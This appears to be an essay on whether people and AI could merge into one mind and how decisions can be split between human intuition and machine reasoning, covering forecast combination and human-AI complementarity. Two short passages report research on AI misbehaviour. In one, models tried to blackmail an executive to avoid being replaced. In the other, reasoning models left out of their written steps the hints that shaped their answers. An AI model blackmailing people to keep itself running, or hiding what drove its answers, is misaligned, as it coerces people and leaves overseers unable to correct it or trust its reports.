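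One weakness of this standard is that no real person is fully consistent. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* points out that individuals often have conflicting beliefs and desires, so a few conflicts shouldn't stop a couple from counting as one agent. But it is hard to say how many conflicts would be too many. Rovane's emphasis on commitment helps, because people can be committed to consistency without achieving it. It is much less clear whether software can have such a commitment or can only be good at removing contradictions.

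### One stream of experience

A company might have consistent aims but feel nothing. Many people would say that a mind needs consciousness, and that two minds become one only if they share a single stream of it.

The best-known evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, usually to treat severe epilepsy. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a typical experiment. Researchers show a word on the patient's left, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient, who speaks with the left hemisphere, reports seeing nothing. But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out the object the word names. When researchers ask about the choice, the patient may make up a reason. In one boy, the right hemisphere chose racing driver as his future career, while the left chose draughtsman.

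Some researchers conclude that cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, can split one stream of consciousness into two. If so, a good enough connection between a person and a machine might join two streams into one. People born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems because their hemispheres communicate by other routes, so the new connection wouldn't have to copy it.

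Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins with a natural connection of this kind. A bridge joins their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body, and Krista reacts when Tatiana eats food Krista dislikes. The twins also describe talking to each other inside their heads, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this. The twins may share much of their experience, but they remain two people with different tastes in food.

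Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious, so an AI may have no experience to share with a person. If a chatbot isn't conscious, the only stream of experience is the user's, and reading the chatbot's words adds to it just as reading a newspaper does. If the chatbot is conscious, there are two streams, and exchanging messages doesn't join them any more than exchanging letters joins the minds of two penfriends.

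An implant could put an AI's output straight into the user's experience, much as a cochlear implant does with sound. If the AI weren't conscious, the user might have a richer stream of experience, but it would still be hers alone. If the AI were conscious, its stream and hers might combine, or they might continue side by side, as some researchers think two streams do in split-brain patients.

It would be very hard to tell which had happened. Experiments can't show directly whether the Hogan twins share one experience or have two similar ones. Zohny and Savulescu add that a fully merged pair might contain two consciousnesses, only one of which could report its experiences. Similarly, a split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere doesn't know what the other one experiences. So if an implant user insisted that she felt like one person, that would prove little.

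Philosophers also disagree about whether groups can be conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that group agents have no conscious experience. He draws on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Danaher and Petersen mention Eric Schwitzgebel's opposing argument that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. If List is right, a person and an AI could form one agent that has no experience of its own.

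### Linked brains and mixed results

Researchers have already linked human brains in a crude way. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, in which three people played a game similar to Tetris. Two of them could see the screen, and a computer read from their brain signals whether they wanted to turn a block. Magnetic stimulation at the back of the head passed their decisions to the third player, who couldn't see the screen but had to choose what to do. The senders then saw the choice and could send feedback. The players were a team rather than one mind, because the receiver weighed two messages and made a separate decision.

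In one experiment, three monkeys jointly used their brain activity to steer a marker to a target in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled only two dimensions, so none could reach the target alone, and none knew that the others existed. Most philosophical accounts of acting together require the members to intend to act together. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that these accounts fail here, because the monkeys seem to have solved the task as a collective.

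They expect that people in similar networks could make decisions that nobody in the network recognised as their own. A computer might also contribute ideas as a "co-thinker", although they knew of no such application in 2023. They distinguish weak links, through which individuals collaborate, from strong links, which create a new joint entity. Losing track of whose idea was whose wouldn't be enough to show that a link was strong, because this often happens in ordinary committees too.

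Danaher and Petersen treat rational unity and unity of experience as separate scales, so a pair can be high on one and low on the other. They argue that a society high on both might be desirable, partly because its members would be more intimate and impartial. The idea of the extended mind adds another way for a person and a machine to be united. The entries below are rough, and philosophers would dispute several of them.

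| Case | Does one belong to the other's mind? | One set of beliefs and aims? | One stream of experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and his notebook | Yes, if minds can extend | Yes, Otto's | Yes, Otto's |
| A chatbot and a user who checks it | No | No | Not a shared one |
| A chatbot and a user who never checks it | Partly | No | Not a shared one |
| A well-run company | Usually not | Largely | Probably not |
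| The Hogan twins | Possibly | No | Partly |
| A future two-way implant and its user | Probably | Possibly | Depends on whether the AI is conscious |

A forecast of "a single intelligence" could therefore come true in one sense and fail in the others. If minds can extend into tools, Otto's notebook was already part of his mind in 1998. If organisations can be agents, some firms that use AI are arguably joint human-machine agents now. But a person and an AI might share one stream of experience in 2100 without anyone being able to prove it.

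### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider, who wrote *Artificial You* (2019), warns that people who seek enhancement might not survive it. She uses an example from a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Doctors put a device called the jewel into a baby's brain, where it learns to copy everything the brain does. By adulthood the copy is perfect, so the owner has her brain removed and leaves the jewel in charge. But the brain and the jewel had existed side by side for years, and she was presumably conscious because of the brain. Schneider sees no reason why the owner's consciousness would move to the jewel when the surgeon removed the brain. More probably the owner has killed herself and been replaced by a machine with her memories.

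Replacing the brain gradually may not avoid the problem. People could surely survive the replacement of one neuron by a chip. If they couldn't survive the replacement of all of them, there must be a limit, but a limit of 15% seems as arbitrary as one of 75%. Someone who kept buying upgrades could pass the limit without noticing.

Schneider also criticises the idea that a person is a pattern of information, which she attributes to Kurzweil among others. Enhancement changes the pattern, so enough of it might end the person it was meant to improve. A computer could also run two copies of the same pattern, and the two copies couldn't both be the same person.

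Her argument is strongest against replacing brain tissue. Today's implants add electrodes and leave nearly all of the brain in place, and Kurzweil wants to add layers to the neocortex and keep the original. Even with such additions, the biological brain could survive intact but have very little influence on what the combined mind did.

A follower of the British philosopher Derek Parfit could accept much of this without alarm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not being the same person. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of these links. If the jewel has its owner's memories, plans and character, then on Parfit's view she has gained something about as good as ordinary survival, even if the jewel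 isn't strictly her. A follower of Parfit would also stop looking for a limit between 15% and 75%, because once we know how much of the brain and the psychology remains, there may be no further fact about whether it is really the same person.

Zohny and Savulescu apply the same ideas to people who merge with each other. A sudden merger could break the direct links and be a kind of death, they suggest, while a gradual one might preserve them and let both people persist. But a gradual merger can preserve the links from each year to the next and still lose most of those between the beginning and the end. If 95% of the links survived each year, the share left after n years would be

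0.95^n,

which is about 60% after 10 years and 10% after 45. These figures are invented, but ordinary ageing has a similar effect, and few people spend their seventieth birthday mourning the child they used to be. For Parfit, connectedness is a matter of degree, so a slow merger would be more like growing up than like dying.

Parfit's answer is much less comforting if the jewel isn't conscious. It might behave exactly like its owner and remember her wedding in detail without experiencing anything. Schneider has suggested testing whether a chip can support consciousness by temporarily replacing a small part of the brain that does so, then asking the patient whether any experience is missing. But if the chip perfectly copied the neurons' signals, the patient would give the same answer whether or not any experience was missing.

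## What do human and machine reasoning each do better?

If people and machines stay separate, the obvious way to divide work between them is to give each task to whichever does it better. The American psychologist Paul Meehl published the classic comparison in 1954, using simple formulas instead of AI.

Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing how well clinicians (mostly psychologists) and formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The clinicians could weigh everything they knew about a person, while the formulas combined a few facts in a fixed way. The formulas matched or beat the clinicians in almost every study.

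Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions about mental health and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 assessment of Meehl's work, concludes that his verdict "has stood up extremely well".

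Inconsistency explains much of the human disadvantage. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each score and used those weights to build a formula for each clinician. On new cases, the formulas nearly always did better than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighed the scores the same way every time.

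### Broken legs

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception, the "broken leg" case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data on cinema visits.

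Some psychologists, including Gordon Allport, objected more broadly. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl defended the use of group statistics for individuals. A court has to decide without knowing what a person will do, and over many cases it will make fewer mistakes by following the frequencies, unless it has extra information about the person, as in the broken-leg example.

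People also think they have spotted decisive evidence when they haven't. As a young man, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he knew each one and could tell how they would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted even after he learned this.

### When can intuition be trusted?

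Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. These commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they mostly agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. This works only if the surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn them.

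Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers later questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

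Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave the disease to the patients he suspected and must have made his hunches look accurate.

People can't tell whether an intuition is reliable from how confident they feel, because a bad intuition feels much like a good one. They can't tell from a person's job title either, because most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud.

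By this account, formulas have a clear advantage in two opposite situations. When cues are weak, a formula can find them and use them consistently. When a task is almost perfectly predictable, as with driverless trains at an airport, the main danger is that a person's attention will lapse. People have a better chance in between, when the cues are good but a formula is hard to build because there are few similar cases, the outcome is hard to measure or conditions keep changing.

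### The usual division

In 2018 the information scientist Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi proposed a way for organisations to divide work between AI and people. AI would handle complex problems with too much data for a person to analyse, and people would handle uncertain or ambiguous ones, where they could rely on intuition.

In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) divide the work similarly but want to combine the results in one model. They call a model that learns from both formal analysis and human intuition a centaur, which is a stricter use of the word than when it describes the consultants who worked with GPT-4. They think intuition is most useful when data are missing, time is short or there are few similar cases to learn from. In work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients, a centaur performed best, an algorithm came second and human experts came last. The experts' intuition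 improved the algorithm even though the experts alone did worse than the algorithm alone.

Saghafian and Idan describe a centaur as a "strong merge" and compare it to two companies merging. But the doctors whose intuition went into the model are still separate people who can disagree with it, so it isn't a merger in the strict sense.

The usual division of strengths between people and AI is still popular, but it has become hard to state consistently. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, credits people with creativity, judgment and social intelligence, and AI with data processing, pattern recognition and never getting tired. If Simon was right that intuition is pattern recognition, much of the work Jarrahi gave to people falls to AI on this list.

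### Language models do both jobs

A language model learns from examples rather than written rules. Software breaks a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The model then learns which tokens tend to appear in which contexts and uses this to predict the next one. It can finish a sentence grammatically without using explicit grammar rules, much as a native speaker can. This is intuitive reasoning, closer to what the nurses did than to Meehl's formulas.

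Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can check those steps, so the same model can also do structured reasoning.

Saghafian and Idan reply that written steps are the opposite of intuition, which depends on tacit knowledge that people gain from experience and struggle to put into words. They are right about the steps, but the network that produces each step also has largely tacit knowledge.

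The written steps may also leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them. People don't reliably report their own reasoning either, as the nurses showed. This often doesn't matter, since a proof can be valid whatever its author was thinking, but it matters a great deal if someone accepts a conclusion because the steps look sincere and doesn't check them.

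"Structured" and "intuitive" therefore describe tasks better than they describe people or AI. If people keep a lasting advantage, it probably lies in something more specific than intuition. How similar people and AI are also depends partly on what engineers choose to build. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes AI that models human perception, learning and decisions from AI that achieves large-scale performance by optimising on data, and argues for connecting the two in systems that extend human thinking.

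### Facts that nobody has written down

One possible human advantage is private and local information. A shopkeeper knows that her best customer is moving away, and a doctor notices that a patient can't look her in the eye when he says he has stopped drinking. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, these are facts the machine lacks, so they give people an advantage even over a machine that reasons better than they do.

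Language models have weakened this advantage because they accept almost anything that a person can describe. Meehl's formula accepted only the facts that its designers had chosen, so it could not account for a broken leg even if someone knew about it. A chatbot told that the professor has broken his leg can work out as well as anyone that he will stay at home. Since 2023, AI companies have also been connecting their assistants to users' email and files, so a machine may now receive such information before a person does.

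People's remaining role is to notice things and pass them on. Some knowledge is hard to pass on because it is tacit, such as how firm a healthy abdomen feels under the hand. In other cases, the person doesn't mention a fact because they don't realise it is relevant. This role could last a long time because people are in the right place to notice things, rather than because they are cleverer, although cameras, sensors and robots would reduce it.

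### Theories that go beyond the data

Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) argues that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a causal theory, believe it despite the existing evidence, and run experiments that produce new evidence.

In one thought experiment, a language model in 1633 is trained on everything published up to that year. Nearly all of its texts would place the earth at the centre of the universe, so it would tell Galileo that he was deluded. Its answers would be much more favourable to astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had endorsed in print.

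Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The eminent physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. LeConte had plenty of data but had picked the wrong variable. In 1903, after another inventor's machine had failed in public, the New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks after that failure. Their theory divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to do.

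Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the Wright brothers as their example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions. This is a serious difficulty for their argument, because many inventors ignored the evidence with as much determination as the Wrights and wrecked their machines or were killed. The Wrights differed from them largely in how they tested their ideas, and a machine can test ideas too.

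AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on problems in mathematics and computing. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system runs and scores each version, then builds on the best ones. It found a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best known method since 1969 had needed 49. Felin and Holweg had written that language models could not produce new knowledge except by random flukes. Some of AlphaEvolve's proposals may well be flukes, but scoring them allows the system to keep the good ones and develop them further.

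The model of 1633 treats the most common opinion as the truth, and a model that only imitates text might do much the same. Developers now also reward models during training for answers that a computer can check, such as a correct solution or a program that runs. A model trained this way can learn that a popular answer is wrong, at least in subjects where answers are easy to check.

But people gave AlphaEvolve its problems and decided how to score the results. Felin and Holweg consider choosing and framing a problem a higher skill than solving one, and this part of their argument is stronger. Flight also shows why fast checking matters, since nobody could score a wing design in a fraction of a second in 1903. Felin and Holweg said they were describing AI up to 2024 and that future systems might match the reasoning they attributed to people.

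### Learning from a few examples

Children learn to talk from remarkably little language. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in the first five years. The language models of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens. If a token is roughly a word, the ratio is

13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 36,500,000 ≈ 356,000.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a child also sees, touches and tastes things, and inherits a brain that evolved over millions of years. Even so, a gap that large suggests that children learn differently from machines.

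A trained model doesn't necessarily need many examples of each new task. *Theory Is All You Need* points to a test of this, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5%. In 2024 the puzzles had still looked like good evidence that AI couldn't solve unfamiliar problems.

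A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to what the Wright brothers did. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so they have to try things and see what happens. People can solve all of its games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software OpenAI designed to help the model manage its context, it scored 99.9%.

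People may still be the more efficient learners over a lifetime, but that matters more to a company training a model than to someone deciding which jobs to give it. A user gets the model after it has trained on trillions of words, and needs to know how well it learns from a few new examples. Models now do this very well on small, self-contained puzzles, such as grid puzzles, but those results are weak evidence of how well a model would learn the habits of one family business over several years.

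### Having something to lose

Unlike an AI system, a surgeon who makes a mistake may lose sleep, her reputation and her licence. Kahneman and Klein suggest that direct consequences make experts more careful about the limits of their knowledge. Weather forecasters and engineers, for instance, tend to refuse questions outside their field and refer people to someone who knows more.

A stake in the outcome doesn't reliably improve judgment, though. In the puzzle experiments on cognitive surrender, people kept accepting a faulty assistant's answers even when they earned money for being right. A stake can also distort judgment, which is why surgeons generally don't operate on their own children.

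AI systems sometimes behave as if they had something to lose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms, and some models tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Whether or not the models wanted anything, avoiding replacement is the wrong kind of stake for a partner to have; patients, for example, want their doctor to care about what happens to them rather than about keeping her job.

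The better argument for keeping a human role is responsibility. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, observe that AI can apply rules consistently and record how a team reached its decision, but can't bear responsibility for harm. A hospital can discipline a doctor and a patient can sue her, which is a reason to give her the final say even when her judgment is no better than the machine's.

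### Sharing reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez and colleagues draw on research into how groups of people think together. They split each of three functions between AI and people, a finer division than "analysis" and "intuition".

| Function | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Keeps track of goals, and points out hidden assumptions and contradictions | Judge context and values, question the AI's output, take responsibility |
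| Memory | Stores and retrieves records, and tracks who knows what | Check that information is accurate and up to date, and add what they know from experience |
| Attention | Watches continuously, flags anomalies and ranks what is urgent | Handle ambiguous or unfamiliar cases, and redirect the team |

People also design the team, deciding who may overrule whom and when to refer a case to someone more senior, while AI handles the routine work. Anita Williams Woolley, one of the researchers, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that AI should expand what people can notice, remember and reason through.

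The division of work between people and AI depends on their weaknesses as well as their strengths. AI can retrieve an old record instantly, but it can also invent one and present it confidently. People are good at sensing that something is odd, but they get tired and miss routine warnings. If AI does all the monitoring, they may stop paying attention and miss the odd cases too.

This is a framework for designing teams, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence behind it comes from laboratories, prototypes and small trials. It also mixes two kinds of reason for assigning roles. AI watches the data because it does this better than people, whereas people sign off on decisions because somebody has to be answerable. Better AI could overturn the first kind of assignment within a year or two, but the second would last until people changed their views or laws about who should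 answer for a mistake.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different mistakes, though measured results for real teams may differ. Their example is medical diagnosis, where AI recognises patterns and doctors consider the patient's circumstances and values. These roles can change several times during a single case.

### A patient with a parrot

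Suppose a man of 52 sees his doctor with a fever, a headache and a cough, and an X-ray shows pneumonia. An AI system applies a standard severity score, which gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or over. He scores zero, so the system recommends treating him at home with amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. The system does the structured reasoning here, and anyone with the same five facts could check the result.

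Three days later he is no better. His score is still zero, but the doctor has seen hundreds of chest infections and feels that something about this one is wrong, though she can't say why. Her intuition is worth taking seriously because she has years of practice and usually finds out within days whether her patients recover. She asks what has changed at home. He says his aunt has died and left him her parrot.

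The form had no question about parrots. The doctor types the story into a language model, which suggests psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds. The model has recognised a possible cause, and the doctor now does the structured work of checking it. She learns that the parrot arrived ten days before the fever, which fits the usual five to fourteen days between infection and symptoms. The bird has also been off its food. Amoxicillin works poorly against psittacosis, which would explain why it hasn't helped over the last three days. She orders a specific test and decides to change the treatment without waiting for the result. Another doctor could examine and dispute each of her reasons.

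She chooses a different antibiotic, doxycycline, and the machine resumes the structured work. It checks the prescription against the patient's allergies and other medicines, and finds that he takes an antacid that would stop his body from absorbing the drug properly. The doctor had forgotten about the antacid. She tells him to take the two several hours apart and signs the prescription.

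## When can a pair be more accurate than its better member?

In the parrot example, the doctor and the machine each supplied something the other had missed. A pair can beat its better member if the weaker member is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, and if someone can tell which one to trust when they disagree. The possible gain depends largely on error correlation, which is how far the two tend to be wrong on the same cases.

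### Two guesses at a pumpkin's weight

Suppose a farmer and an AI system guess the weights of pumpkins at a village show. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let a be the AI's typical error and h the farmer's, where a typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the farmer's error doesn't help predict the AI's, close to 1 if they nearly always miss in the same direction and in proportion, and negative if the farmer tends to guess too high when the AI guesses too low.

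The pair combines the guesses by giving the farmer's a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. The average squared error of the result, called its variance, is

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rah.

The first two terms come from each party's own errors, which shrink because each guess counts only in part. The last term comes from the errors they share. Bates and Granger found the weight that makes the total as small as possible in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the formula:

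w = (a² − rah) ÷ (a² + h² − 2rah).

The bottom of the fraction is positive unless the two parties make identical errors, so the top determines the sign of the farmer's weight. That weight is positive only if r is less than a/h.

If the AI is typically wrong by 1 kg and the farmer by 2 kg, that limit is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, the farmer's weight is

(1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 + 4 − 0.8) = 0.6 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 14%.

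If the AI estimates 40 kg and the farmer estimates 43.5 kg, the best combined estimate is 40.5 kg. Its error variance is about 9% lower than the AI's alone, even though the farmer's typical error is twice as large as the AI's.

If a new version of the AI halves its typical error to 0.5 kg, the weight on the farmer's estimate drops to about 1%, even though he is as accurate as before. Asking him then reduces the variance by less than 0.5%.

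| AI's typical error | Farmer's typical error | Error correlation | Farmer's best weight | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2 kg | −0.2 | 24% | 34% |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 0.2 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 kg | 2 kg | 0.2 | 1% | 0.3% |

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that with the best weights, the variance of a combined forecast is no greater than that of the best single one. But somebody has to know those weights. If the farmer and the first AI get equal weight, the variance is 1.45, or 45% higher than the AI's alone. Any weight for the farmer above about 29% makes the pair less accurate than the AI. With the improved AI the limit is below 3%, so better AI makes it easier to give a person too much weight.

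When the correlation is above the limit, the best weight for the farmer is negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is minus one third, so if the AI says 40 kg and the farmer says 43 kg, the best guess is 39 kg. Both have probably guessed too high, and the farmer's larger error shows that the correction should be downward. Radchenko and colleagues warn that negative weights are unstable, because a small mistake in estimating the correlation can change them a lot.

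### Eight ways a decision can turn out

A doctor deciding whether a growth is dangerous can't average a yes or no with an AI's answer. For decisions like this, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts which answers were right. The person answers, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the paper's seven medical datasets.

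| Code | Person | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
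| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

Human correction means that when the person and the AI disagree and the final decision follows the person, the AI is wrong more often than right. In the table's codes, 101 has to be more common than 010. Algorithmic correction means that when the final decision follows the AI instead, the person is wrong more often than right, so 011 has to be more common than 100.

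The theorem takes only a little subtraction. Write N(101) for the number of cases with that pattern, and so on. Cases in which the AI and the final decision are both right cancel out, which leaves

(final decisions right) − (AI answers right) = [N(101) − N(010)] + [N(001) − N(110)].

The same subtraction for the person gives

(final decisions right) − (person's answers right) = [N(011) − N(100)] + [N(001) − N(110)].

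The second bracket, which is the same in both lines, counts cases in which the person and the AI agreed but the final decision differed from their shared answer. It is zero if the pair always keeps an answer on which the two agree. Under this condition, the pair beats the AI exactly when there is human correction and beats the person exactly when there is algorithmic correction, so complementarity occurs exactly when both kinds of correction are present.

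This is arithmetic more than a theory of how people think, so there is little reason to doubt it. But like the definition of complementarity, it can be applied only once the true answers are known.

### Knee scans and colonoscopies

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans. They were right in 76.3% of the 1,548 cases before they saw the AI's answer and in 77.3% after. The AI alone was right in 80.2%. Its help made the radiologists more accurate (augmentation) but did not make the pair more accurate than its better member (complementarity).

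The radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases (46%), so human correction failed. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right in 46 of 67 cases (69%), so algorithmic correction held.

In the colorectal study, endoscopists judged video clips of growths with help from a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone were right 76.9% of the time and the AI alone 72.9%. With the AI's help, the endoscopists' final decisions were right 80.2% of the time, 3.3 points better than their score alone. They were right in 79% of the cases where they overruled the AI and 60% of the cases where they gave way to it.

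Neither dataset meets the agreement condition. Doctors abandoned a shared answer in 12 knee cases and in 418 of the 10,580 colorectal cases. In the colorectal study, these changes helped slightly, because doctors corrected 245 shared mistakes and replaced 173 shared correct answers with wrong ones. Without the changes, the gain would still have been about 2.7 points. Campagner and colleagues cover such cases with a more general theorem, which in effect keeps the second bracket and requires both totals to be positive.

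The counts also show that a low error correlation isn't enough for a pair to beat its better member. In the knee study, the correlation between whether the radiologists were right and whether the AI was right was only about 0.04, and a perfect judge of their disagreements would have reached 94.6% accuracy. In the colorectal study, the correlation was about 0.36, and a perfect judge would have reached only 87%. The knee pairs therefore had the better opportunity to gain from working together, but they didn't use it.

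Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can suppress human involvement. Their figures don't fit that explanation well. The radiologists kept their first answer in 87% of disagreements, so if anything they deferred too little. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is right in more of the disagreements, so a person who usually keeps her own answer will be wrong more often than right in those cases.

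In three of the seven datasets, the pair was more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. The doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four. Five datasets, including the knee study, used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The pair also did better than either member in both studies with real AI, but one of them used only 12 X-ray images. Seven datasets are too few to say how often pairs succeed.

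### Why not follow whoever is more confident?

A natural way to settle disagreements is to ask both parties how sure they are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for weighing their answers can make the pair less accurate than its worse member, even if both parties judge their own reliability perfectly.

They assume each party is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on many days will see rain on 60% of them. The following twenty days show what can still go wrong.

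| Days | Person's chance of rain | AI's chance of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Rain |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Rain |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | Dry |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | Dry |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The person gives a 60% chance of rain on five days, and it rains on three of them. She gives a 20% chance on the other fifteen, and it rains on three of those. The AI has the same record. If each predicts rain whenever their forecast is above 50%, each is right on 15 days out of 20.

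If the pair now follows whoever is more confident, it gets only 12 days right, fewer than either forecaster alone. A 20% chance of rain means 80% confidence that it will stay dry, so the pair predicts dry weather on all six days when the forecasters disagree, and it is wrong each time. Averaging the two chances gives 40% on those days, which leads to the same six errors.

The example is contrived, but the theorem implies that similar ones exist for almost every rule. A rule is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the circumstances. This is a weak requirement, since the rule doesn't have to match the better party. Peng and colleagues show that every reliable rule in effect follows the same party every time. Other rules can fail because a forecaster's 80% is correct on average over all days, but may be far from correct on the days when the other forecaster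 disagrees.

The theorem allows one exception, when a calibrated party is completely certain and not just 95% sure. Following that party is then always safe, because nothing the other knows could change the answer. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's example of predicting that a man will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg.

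This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Averaging often works well when errors are independent. A pair can also get around the theorem by studying its record. Over the twenty days, it rained whenever the forecasters disagreed and stayed dry whenever they agreed. If that pattern continued, a rule based on it would be right every day. Finding such a rule requires knowing how the two parties' answers, taken together, relate to the truth, which neither party can learn by examining its own confidence.

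### Counting the same evidence twice

People also tend to treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independence can matter. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it, and each wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. If only one gives an opinion and it is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is about 83%.

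But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its flag adds no information, and the chance of disease remains 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the flag for independent confirmation would put the chance at 83%.

Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of clues, some known to the person and some to the AI. They define overlap as

(clues known to both) ÷ (clues known to the AI).

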